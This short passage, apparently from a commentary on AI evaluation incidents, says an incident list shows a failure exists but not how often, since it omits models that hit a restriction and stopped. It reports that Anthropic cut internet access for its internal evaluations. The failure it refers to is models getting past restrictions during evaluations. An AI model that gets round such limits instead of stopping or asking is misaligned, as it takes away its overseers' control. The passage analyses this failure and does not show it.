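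A list of incidents proves that a kind of failure happens but doesn't give its rate, because it leaves out the times a model met a restriction and stopped. It also doesn't show how the models would have behaved with a person on call to answer them. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all of its internal evaluations. This measure does not rely on the models learning to ask.
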